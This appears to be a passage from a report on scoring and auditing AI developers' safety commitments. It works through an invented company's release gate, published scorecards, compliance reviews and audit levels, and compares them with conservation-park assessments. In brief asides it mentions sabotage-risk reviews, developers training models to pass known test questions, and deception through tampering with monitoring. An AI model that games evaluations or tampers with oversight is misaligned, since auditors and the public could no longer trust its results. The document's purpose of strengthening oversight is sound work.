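A park with 54 points from the 30 main questions gets 54 ÷ 90, or 60%. If two of the questions don't apply to it, the maximum falls to 84 and the same 54 points give 64%. Assessors sometimes score such questions zero instead of leaving them out. Stolton and Dudley cite an evaluation for the Global Environment Facility which found that a zero on the question about Indigenous people could mean either that none lived in the park or that the managers had ignored those who did.

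METT adds up the points from each question, so a strong score on one can offset a weak score on another. The questions also carry equal weight, so a point for maintaining equipment counts as much as a point for keeping out poachers.

Stolton and colleagues, who designed METT, write that they did not design the total as a "pass" or "fail", and that changes at a single park show up best in the answers to individual questions or groups of questions. Stolton and Dudley also regard separate scores for the six elements of management as a better indicator than the total. Managers who want a pass mark can use a separate standard, such as IUCN's Green List, which starts from an assessment like METT. Outside experts then judge whether the park meets the standard.

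### Ten answers about Larkmoor's release gate

Suppose the auditor asks ten questions about Larkmoor's release gate, the rule that holds back any model able to break into three of ten simulated company networks.

| Group | Question | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Has Larkmoor named the harm it wants to prevent? | 3 | The policy names break-ins to company networks. |
| Written rules | Can outsiders check the threshold? | 3 | Three of ten networks |
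| Written rules | Is there a public list of the models covered? | 3 | The list is on Larkmoor's website. |
| Written rules | Is a named person responsible? | 3 | The chief safety officer |
| Resources | Are there enough testers? | 2 | One post out of six is vacant. |
| Resources | Does the budget cover the promised tests? | 2 | Yes, but the team postponed other planned work. |
| Resources | Do the testers have the right skills? | 3 | All of them have done similar work before. |
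| Enforcement | Can staff stop a release? | 2 | The software blocks unsigned models, but the chief executive might be able to insist on a signature. |
| Enforcement | Did the tests cover the released version? | 0 | Nobody recorded which version the team tested. |
| Enforcement | Does Larkmoor control special access by outsiders? | 0 | Sales staff gave three customers a version with the misuse filter off. |

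Larkmoor gets 21 points out of 30, or 70%. By group, it gets 12 out of 12 for written rules (100%), 7 out of 9 for resources (78%) and 2 out of 9 for enforcement (22%).

A dangerous model could reach customers even though Larkmoor got four perfect marks for written rules and its total of 70% suggests a fairly good company. Its sales staff can give customers a version of the assistant without using the release software. And since nobody recorded which version the team tested, nobody can be sure that the version on sale is below the threshold.

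Weakest-link scoring deals with this by capping the result at the worst essential answer, much as the MPA Guide's decision tree does for harmful activities. Before scoring, the auditor decides which questions are essential, meaning that the promise cannot work if any of them scores 0. For the release gate, these are the questions about the threshold, the power to stop a release, the version tested and special access. Larkmoor scores 0 on the last two, so its promise is not in force and goes back to "adopted" on the grid. The auditor had rated it higher after watching the release software block an unsigned model. That test was sound, but it covered only one of the ways a model can leave the company.

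### Weights and blanks

An auditor who thinks 70% is too generous could give enforcement more weight. If enforcement counts for half of the total and the other two groups for a quarter each, Larkmoor's score falls, but not very far:

0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 78 + 0.5 × 22 ≈ 56%

Enforcement would need 58% of the weight for the total to fall to 50%. Even that score would be misleading, because a gate that people can walk around doesn't provide half the protection of a working one.

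An auditor who leaves the weights alone is still choosing how much each topic counts. Written rules make up 40% of Larkmoor's total only because the auditor asked four questions about them. A scorecard's designer can raise a company's mark by adding questions about things it does well, and may do so by accident because documents are the easiest thing to ask about.

The auditor also needs a rule for unanswered questions. Suppose Larkmoor had refused to answer the two questions on which it scored 0. If the auditor left them out, as METT does with irrelevant questions, the score would be 21 out of 24, or 88%, and Larkmoor would have gained 18 percentage points by refusing. Counting a refusal as 0 keeps the score at 70% and removes that incentive, but it is unfair to a company that has good controls and good reasons for not describing them.

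The best solution is to give a range. With both answers unknown, Larkmoor would score between 21 and 27 out of 30, so the auditor would report 70 to 90%. A wide range shows that the company has disclosed too little for anyone to judge it.

### When to use each kind of score

Additive scoring suits things that can partly replace each other. Larkmoor's skilled testers can do some of the missing tester's work, so averaging the answers on resources is reasonable. Weakest-link scoring suits controls that must all hold, because someone who wants a dangerous model needs only one way to get it. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether the gate would stop such a model should therefore look at the weakest essential answer.

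The group scores are for Larkmoor's managers, who can see from the 22% that more money or another policy document is not the top priority at the gate. They need the individual answers to decide what to do next.

The total is useful mainly for following one company over time with the same questions, and even then it can mislead. Suppose that next year Larkmoor fills its vacancy and enlarges its budget, so that all three resource answers score 3. Its total rises to 23 out of 30, or 77%, but the gate is still not in force. If Larkmoor instead raised both zeros to 2 but lost its most skilled testers, cutting its skills score from 3 to 1, the total would also be 23, but the gate would be working.

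Weakest-link scoring can hide progress. Larkmoor could fix one of its two zeros and see no change in the result, which would discourage the people who did the work. The result is also sensitive to mistakes. If the auditor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 0 on each question, the chance of at least one false zero among *n* essential questions is 1 − 0.95^*n*. For four questions that is about 19%, and for ten it is 40%. The list of essential questions should therefore be short, and the auditor should check every 0 with the company before publishing it.

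### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues used additive scoring. They took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, from the White House commitments. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish.

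Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which don't define, for example, what a company must do to be "advancing privacy".

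The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
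|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its summary gives an average of 17% and 11 zeros, while its detailed results give 23% and 10 zeros. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. Either way the average is the lowest of the eight, but anyone using the data should check Palantir's entry first.

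The top row is high partly because of how the researchers scored questions that did not apply. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they had nothing to mark, but the researchers usually gave them the points anyway. Anthropic got four points this way. Under METT's rule, which leaves such questions out, its score would have fallen from 24 out of 30 (80%) to 20 out of 26 (77%). The choice of rule matters more at the bottom of the ranking. A company with 11 points, four of them for questions that did not apply, would drop from 37% to 27%.

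Weighting also affects the ranking. Public reporting has seven indicators and model-weight security only three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much. The researchers also published an average that gives each commitment equal weight. By that measure, the overall average falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft (74%) overtakes Google (72%).

Weakest-link scoring would work here only if the essential commitments were chosen first. If the lowest of the eight scores capped the result, 12 of the 16 companies would get zero. Anthropic, which came second overall, would be one of them, because the researchers found no adequate evidence that it supported work on problems such as climate change or helped to train students and workers. Those activities are worthwhile, but a company can keep its models safe without them.

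### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute uses a panel instead of a checklist. For its Summer 2026 index, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, safety benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run on a model), other organisations' research and reports from credible news outlets. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, mainly about matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protection.

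Seven outside specialists in AI research and governance then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, judging them against fixed standards rather than against each other. Each specialist decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

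| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
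| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. If each company's lowest domain grade capped its overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. That may be a fair summary of how ready they are for such systems, but it would give Meta the same grade as Mistral, even though Meta did better in every other domain.

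Some of the overall letter grades depend on rounding, and the institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI's 0.65 is just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the index lists its grade as a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. The institute emphasizes that no company scored above C+, but Anthropic would have received a B- if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade.

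Changes in grades since the previous edition may partly reflect changes to the index itself. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, and those of xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, but the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and the other on military use.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering may have raised their scores, because it gave the reviewers more evidence and is itself one of the indicators for information sharing. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer surveys. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh place in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, but it also had serious failings unrelated to the survey. For example, people had reportedly used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

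### Undone or undisclosed

Like the zeros for weight security, other low marks on both scorecards can reflect either poor safety work or poor disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe a zero on attacking its own image model to find weaknesses. Adobe does run such tests, but its documents did not make clear which risks they covered. Anthropic got a zero on limiting access to model weights because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning the weights.

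Justified secrecy doesn't explain all the zeros for weight security. On each of the three indicators, at least one company had published something about its practices and received credit. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, had described a secure research environment with access controls. Other companies could probably reveal as much without helping thieves.

The Future of Life Institute avoids part of the problem by not grading companies on how well they protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. That is fairer to the companies, but a reader who looks only at the grades would not learn that one of the most important safeguards was not graded.

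High marks need checking too, because some are based on documents. Anthropic got a point for detecting insider threats because its safety framework indicated that it had a programme to do this. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

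In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic earned a B- for its safety framework, which reviewers considered the most detailed, even though one of them wrote that the company's retreat on pausing had undermined frameworks across the industry. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, have published no framework but still got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. But the institute's reviewers also use news reports, so they can adjust a score when a company's policies look better than its conduct. Wang and colleagues' rules don't allow this. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers then marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it.

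Eight companies had published accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of them. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting, because the commitment on sharing was about information that is not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not make clear that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company says it has done about it. Such a page gives an auditor a list to check, though it does not prove that the company did those things.

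### When reviewers disagree

An average can hide disagreement among reviewers. If two reviewers give a company a B and two give it a D, the average is a C, the same as if all four had given it a C. Readers of the Future of Life Institute's index cannot tell which happened, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade for each domain without naming the reviewers.

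Some of the reviewers' comments show disagreement, including about missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance. The reviewers also bring strong views to the work. One of them, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in the Future of Life Institute's summary of the index. A panel of people who worry less about catastrophe might have graded the companies differently on existential safety.

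Wang and colleagues' method is easier to check. They published all 480 scores with a reason for each, so a company that objects to a zero can cite any document they missed. But their yes-or-no answers are cruder, because a company that lets one outside specialist test a model for a week can get the same point as one that brings in several teams for months.

### How many questions concern enforcement

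Few of the indicators in either scorecard concern enforcement, and neither scorecard was designed to measure only that. The count below classes an indicator as enforcement if it covers working controls, the power to apply them, or the company's response when something goes wrong, and as publication if a company can satisfy it by making information or a position public. A few indicators could go in more than one row.

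| What the indicator concerns | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 4 of 30 | 5 of 37 |
| Publication | 7 | 12 |
| Quality of a published policy or plan | 0 | 6 |
| Other matters, such as testing, benchmarks and research | 19 | 14 |

Four of the 30 indicators in Wang and colleagues' study concern enforcement. Three cover weight security, and one covers whether the company gives its trust and safety team enough resources and authority. None of the 30 covers whether a company has ever held back a model. The five enforcement indicators in the institute's index cover stopping customers from training away safeguards, responding to serious incidents, monitoring models used inside the company, the company's legal structure, and its record with employees who raise concerns.

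Enforcement therefore makes up about 13 or 14% of the indicators in each scorecard, compared with 30% of the questions about Larkmoor's release gate. Its weight in the institute's index may be higher or lower than its share of the indicators, because reviewers can weight some indicators more heavily than others.

In Wang and colleagues' study, companies got 64% of the available points for public reporting but between 16% and 20% on the four enforcement indicators, depending on which figures for Palantir are right. Part of that gap must come from secrecy about security. But a company could get no points on the four enforcement indicators and still score 87% overall, which would have put it in first place. Anyone using the study to judge whether promises are enforced should read those four answers separately.

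## Who does the scoring and what they may see

An auditor who visited Larkmoor gave its release gate 70%. Nobody had told the safety team about the three customers with an unfiltered model. If the team had filled in the form itself, it might honestly have given 3 points instead of 0 for control over outsiders' access, which would have raised the total to 80%.

Self-assessments can be wrong because people lack information or because they exaggerate. Conservationists have some evidence on both problems, since METT relies mainly on answers from park managers and their partners.

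### How far to trust park managers

Stolton and colleagues cite a Global Environment Facility review which found that METT scores were 10% lower when community members, campaign groups and outside experts took part than when only managers and staff did. If that means a tenth lower, a park rated 60% by its own staff would get 54% from a mixed group. The outsiders may have corrected answers that were too generous, but the review found only a correlation, and parks that invite outsiders may differ from those that don't. For example, a park in dispute with its neighbours has a reason to consult them, and probably also has real problems that lower its score.

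Managers have a financial motive to exaggerate. The Facility requires three METT assessments during each project it funds and measures success by the change in the total score. Coad and colleagues warn that this may encourage overly positive answers at the end of a project. A manager could also gain by marking the park down at the start. Suppose a park's true score rises from 50% to 55%. A manager who takes 5 points off the first score and adds 5 to the last will report a rise from 45% to 60%, three times the real improvement.

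A manager who always overrates the park by 10 points does less harm, because the reported improvement is still correct. But a change in who fills in the form can distort the trend. If staff score the park alone in the first year and villagers join them in the third, the score may fall even though management has improved.

In a 2015 study by Geldmann and colleagues of 722 sites with at least two METT assessments, most scores rose, but about 30% stayed the same or fell. That would be surprising if managers everywhere were inflating their results to please donors. Stolton and colleagues accept that this evidence is not definitive. A manager whose park has deteriorated badly can still report a small decline.

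They also cite two studies which found that managers are well placed to judge the main management issues accurately. This is plausible, since a ranger knows better than a visitor whether the patrol boat's engine works. But one of METT's designers co-wrote both studies, so independent confirmation would be useful.

### Checks in order of cost

Conservationists have tried several ways of making self-assessments more reliable. The table runs roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

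| Check | Use in parks | Equivalent at Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Group discussion | In Zambia, managers, tour and lodge operators and local communities debated the answers. | Safety, security and sales staff answer the questions together. |
| Peer review | Experts who know a site read and question the results. | A safety officer from another company reads the answers and the evidence. |
| Outside assessors | Specialists from outside the park agency help to score it. | A hired specialist scores the release gate with the staff. |
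| Field checks | In Bhutan, assessors visited a selection of parks before finalising the results. | The auditor tries to publish an unsigned model. |
| Independent certification | Outsiders verify that a park meets a fixed standard, such as IUCN's Green List or a similar scheme for tiger reserves. | An accredited body certifies the gate against a published standard. |

Group discussion alone would probably have uncovered Larkmoor's worst failing, as long as someone from sales took part. In Zambia, scores were more accurate when people debated them before settling on them. According to one South African review, no single person is likely to be able to answer every METT question with certainty, and the same must be true at a company with 400 engineers.

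Across more than 300 METT assessments, an average of five people took part, although 14% had only one assessor. The form has boxes for recording what kinds of people took part, but assessors rarely tick them, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a group of five was all rangers or included a fisherman and a scientist. An AI version should require assessors to list every participant's name and department.

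A proper discussion takes time. Stolton and colleagues advise allowing one or two days for a park's first assessment. Coad and colleagues point out that staff may rush an assessment, using as few people as possible, if the project sets aside no money for it. They suggest that donors pay for assessments separately and set rules on who takes part, how long they have and how freely they can argue.

Field visits are probably the most thorough check and the most expensive, according to Stolton and colleagues, so it makes sense to visit only a selection of sites. Certification adds a fixed standard to the self-assessment but does not replace it.

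### The Paper Park Index

Scorers can also avoid relying on managers by asking other people. The Paper Park Index, which Veronica Relano and Daniel Pauly published in 2023, rates marine parks by surveying the perceptions of people with a stake in them. The estimate that 30% of 184 marine areas are protected only in theory comes from this index.

A fisherman knows whether a patrol has ever stopped him, and he doesn't need the park's permission to say so. But he may resent the closure of his old fishing ground, and if nobody has stopped him, he may have been lucky. Surveys like this are most convincing when groups with different interests agree, which is a good reason to report each group's answers separately.

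An AI version could survey current and former employees, outside testers and large customers. The questions should be about events, such as whether respondents have seen a model put into use before its tests were finished, because opinions about a company's "safety culture" are harder to check. At Larkmoor, any of the three favoured customers could have revealed that its version had no misuse filter.

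### Reviewing whether a company follows its own rules

The public scorecards of AI companies rely largely on published documents and on questionnaires, which are another form of self-assessment. A compliance review goes further, in that an independent outside party assesses whether a company is following its safety framework, as Homewood and colleagues (2025) define it in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks they see are risks to information security, extra cost and possible damage to the company's reputation, which they think practices from other industries can partly reduce.

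Anyone planning a review has to settle six questions, and Homewood and colleagues suggest "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" approaches to each. The table gives invented answers for Larkmoor, one set for a modest review and one for a thorough review.

| Question | Modest review | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | An accounting firm with one AI specialist | A team with specialists in security, model testing and company governance |
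| What can they see? | Policies, and written answers from the chief safety officer | Logs, full test results and any employee they ask to interview |
| How do they judge compliance? | Yes or no for each promise | The stage and level of each promise, with the evidence |
| What does the public see? | A one-page conclusion with the reviewers' names | The whole report, minus details that would help an attacker |
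| What happens to the findings? | The board receives them. | Larkmoor delays its next release until it has fixed any essential control that failed. |
| When does it happen? | Once a year | Once a year, and after any serious incident or major release |

The modest review would be cheap, but it would have missed the three customers, because the chief safety officer did not know about them either. If Larkmoor could improve only one row, it should choose the one on what reviewers can see.

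Compliance reviews also avoid some of the hardest problems in testing AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Checking whether someone signed a release form before the release is much easier. But a compliance review can't show that the tests behind the signature were any good, so the auditor needs some technical testing as well.

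### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among its member companies, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. Outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests, try different tests, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks.

Outsiders may rerun a test to confirm its result, usually when that result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. They may also examine whether a test measures the right thing, or look for weak steps in the company's whole argument for releasing a model.

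The Forum is right that a company's staff know its systems best, just as rangers know their park. But outsiders who supply extra skills are helping the company do its work, so their presence doesn't show that anyone has checked that work. The Forum's report also excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, and lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. A company could follow all of the report's advice and still have no outsider check who copies its model weights or whether its safety researchers get the computing power it promised them.

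### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. They argue that a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a developer might protect its public product well but store its model weights carelessly. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

They propose four levels of assurance. The costs are their own rough estimates.

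| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One AI system in several versions, some internal documents and a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
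| 3. High | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Records that reveal any tampering, plus unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, auditors largely take the company's word for what it does. The second level is the lowest that would answer the question about Larkmoor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors at that level could report, for example, that they had repeated the company's own tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

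They recommend the first level for all developers of the most advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading few. In January 2026 they expected the second to become practical by the middle of the year, while the third and fourth still needed research. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that could carry out such audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also stand to benefit from more audits.

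### Audits completed and audits required

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments up to December 2025 and concluded that auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models could commit sabotage among the first examples of a level 1 audit. They also mention an outside review of the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. British and American government institutes had tested other models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

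METR did more of this work in 2026, including its review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. These projects were mainly about the risks from particular models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a level 2 audit, or a review of whether a company has kept every promise in its safety framework.

More audits should follow soon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement adds dates to an accord the companies signed in September, which is separate from the 2023 White House commitments. The new agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

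The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditors, to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts promptly may have to work from the company's existing framework. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Until an auditor has examined something and reported on it, the promise of an audit is adopted at best, and the hiring is not evidence that other promises are in force.

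In the United States, only Illinois requires outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers developers of very large models if they and their affiliated companies together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the laws in California and New York do not require outside audits.

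The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, requires the auditor to say whether the company has substantially complied with the law and to explain any material deviations. It also requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The audit report must describe the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

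This amounts to a compliance review, because the law requires each company to follow its own published framework. But the company writes that framework, and an auditor could hardly find that it had broken a promise as vague as Larkmoor's original one. The auditor should therefore report how much each promise requires as well as whether the company kept it.

Other American rules may follow. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and says Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins. A trial would let a company find mistakes like Larkmoor's a year before it had to publish them.

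### Which records to ask for

An auditor with access to the company should ask for records that staff made as part of their normal work. Documents written for the audit are less useful because their writers knew an auditor would read them.

| Record | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Who approved each model, when, and which results they had seen | A signature dated after the release |
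| Test logs | The version tested, the number of runs and all the results | Only the last, successful run survives. |
| Exceptions | Who waived a rule, for whom, why and until when | Waivers with no end date |
| Access logs | Who copied model weights or used a model without its safeguards | Activity by people who have left the company |
| Computing records | Which projects used the computing power, and how much | A large training run that no project lists |
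| Incident reports | What went wrong and what the company changed | The same fault appears three times. |

Exceptions deserve particular attention because each one shows that somebody wanted to do something the rules forbade, and who approved it. If a company has no exceptions on file, its staff may be following the rules, or they may be breaking them without asking.

Interviews help the auditor understand the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend talking to staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to find out how decisions are made in practice. At Larkmoor, the auditor should also talk to sales staff. The auditor should choose interviewees from the organisation chart, interview them without their managers present, and include a few people who have left.

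Questions about particular events work best. People who were at the same meeting should give much the same answer to "Who was in the room when you approved the March release?" If their answers differ, the auditor has something to investigate, even if nobody has admitted to anything.

### How to choose a sample

A company may release only a dozen models a year, and the auditor can read the file on every one. Access logs are far longer. Suppose that Larkmoor's staff copied model weights 5,000 times last year and that 2% of those copies broke the rules. If the auditor examines 150 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

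1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

A random sample of 150 of the 5,000 copies is enough to detect a careless habit, but if only one copy was a theft, the sample would include it only 3% of the time. The auditor should also look at every suspicious entry, such as copies made in the middle of the night, by people about to leave, or onto machines outside the company. The auditor should check every release made under pressure too, since staff are most likely to skip a step in the week before a launch.

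The auditor has to choose the entries. If the company chooses, the sample shows only that it can find 150 good ones.

Even a perfect sample of the safety team's records can't reveal an event that is missing from them, but the auditor can start from records that someone else keeps. At Larkmoor, an auditor who checked each customer on the approved list would find no problems, but one who looked for the approval behind each sales invoice would soon find three customers who had none.

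Some companies will refuse to hand over some records. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. This is stricter than giving a range of scores, which suits an assessment from public documents. The stricter rule is right here because a company has fewer reasons to hide things from an auditor who is bound to secrecy.

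### Protecting the company's secrets

Developers have real secrets to protect. An auditor who takes away copies of sensitive files creates a second place they can be stolen from, and an auditor who works for several developers could pass ideas between them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on laptops that the company monitors, and that different members of the team see different parts of the most sensitive material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried a software system that protects both the developer's model and the tester's questions, though only on small models not in commercial use. Hiding the questions matters because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass.

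The engrossed Illinois bill lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on site. Those limits make sense for model weights, but applied to minutes of release decisions they could weaken the audit, because an auditor without notes may be unable to show later how she reached her conclusions. One solution would be for the auditor to leave her notes on a locked machine at the company and take away only their hash, which would reveal any later change to the notes.

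The public will see less than the auditor does. Under the Illinois law, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The engrossed bill also requires the company to describe, as far as it safely can, the kind of information it removed and why. The auditor should also review the redactions and object to any that hide a failure without protecting a secret.

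### Who pays the auditor

The largest developers can afford an audit. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the Illinois threshold of $500 million. Finding skilled auditors may be harder than paying for them, since the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few outside organisations could do rigorous assessments. The Illinois penalties add little pressure at first, because the maximum for a first violation, including failure to have an audit done, is also $1 million. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations.

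The bigger difficulty is that the company normally pays its own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about the risk when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. AI auditors would start out in that position because there are only a few large developers.

The engrossed Illinois bill bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. But it doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. For level 3, they want someone other than the developer to pay.

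Somebody also has to check that the auditors are competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors under the White House accord. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California measures, one to develop standards for auditors and another to create a register of auditors and ban anyone not on it from auditing AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A weak audit could do that by giving a company a certificate to show its critics.

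Illinois can already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law, divided among them proportionally. A similar fee would be a better way to pay for the audits, with the state choosing each company's auditor.

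## Checking the score against what happens

An auditor with full access and no financial ties to Larkmoor could still give it a score that is unrelated to whether its models cause harm. Checking for this requires comparing scores with results. *Improving Outcome-Based Effectiveness Assessments of Protected and Conserved Areas* (Salafsky, Mejía Cortez and colleagues, 2026) describes two decades of growing interest in judging parks by what they achieve. In the evidence so far, park scores predict some results and not others.

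### Nine studies of park scores

Coad and colleagues looked for studies that compared management scores with a separate measure of how a park's wildlife or habitat was doing. By then, assessors had completed nearly 18,000 assessments of about 9,000 parks, but the search found only nine such studies. Five reported that parks with better scores had better results, and four found no link.

| Place | Parks | What researchers measured | Counterfactual? | Link with scores? |
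|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 12 | Presence of lions | No | Yes |
| Belize | 72 | Experts' ratings of biodiversity | No | Yes |
| Zambia | 11 | Animals | No | Yes |
| India | 7 | Animals | No | Yes |
| Great Barrier Reef | 1 | Condition of the reef, by theme | No | Yes |
| Kenya | 36 | Condition of bird habitats | No | No |
| Brazilian Cerrado | 26 | Forest cover | Yes | No |
| Amazon Basin | 41 | Frequency of fires | Yes | No |
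| Brazilian Amazon | 66 | Forest cover | Yes | No |

All three studies that estimated what would have happened without the protection (the counterfactual) found no link between a park's score and the difference the park made.

This is awkward for the Global Environment Facility, which relies on METT scores to judge its projects. It assumes that better management will help wildlife because of the Zambian and Indian studies it commissioned. Together, those studies covered 18 parks and had no counterfactual.

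### How matching works

Governments tend to put parks in remote or mountainous places where few people want to clear the forest. Such a park would keep most of its trees even without rangers, so comparing it with the average unprotected forest makes it look more effective than it is. *Earth observation and causal inference in assessing protected area effectiveness* (Papunen, Maeda and Eklund, 2026) reviews 275 analyses that tried to correct for this using satellite or aerial data. Four-fifths of them used matching, which compares protected land with unprotected land that is similar in other ways.

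Suppose a park contains 100 squares of forest, most of them remote. Researchers compare these squares with 100 unprotected ones, most of them near a road.

| | Cleared inside the park | Cleared outside |
|---|---|---|
| Remote squares | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Squares near a road | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
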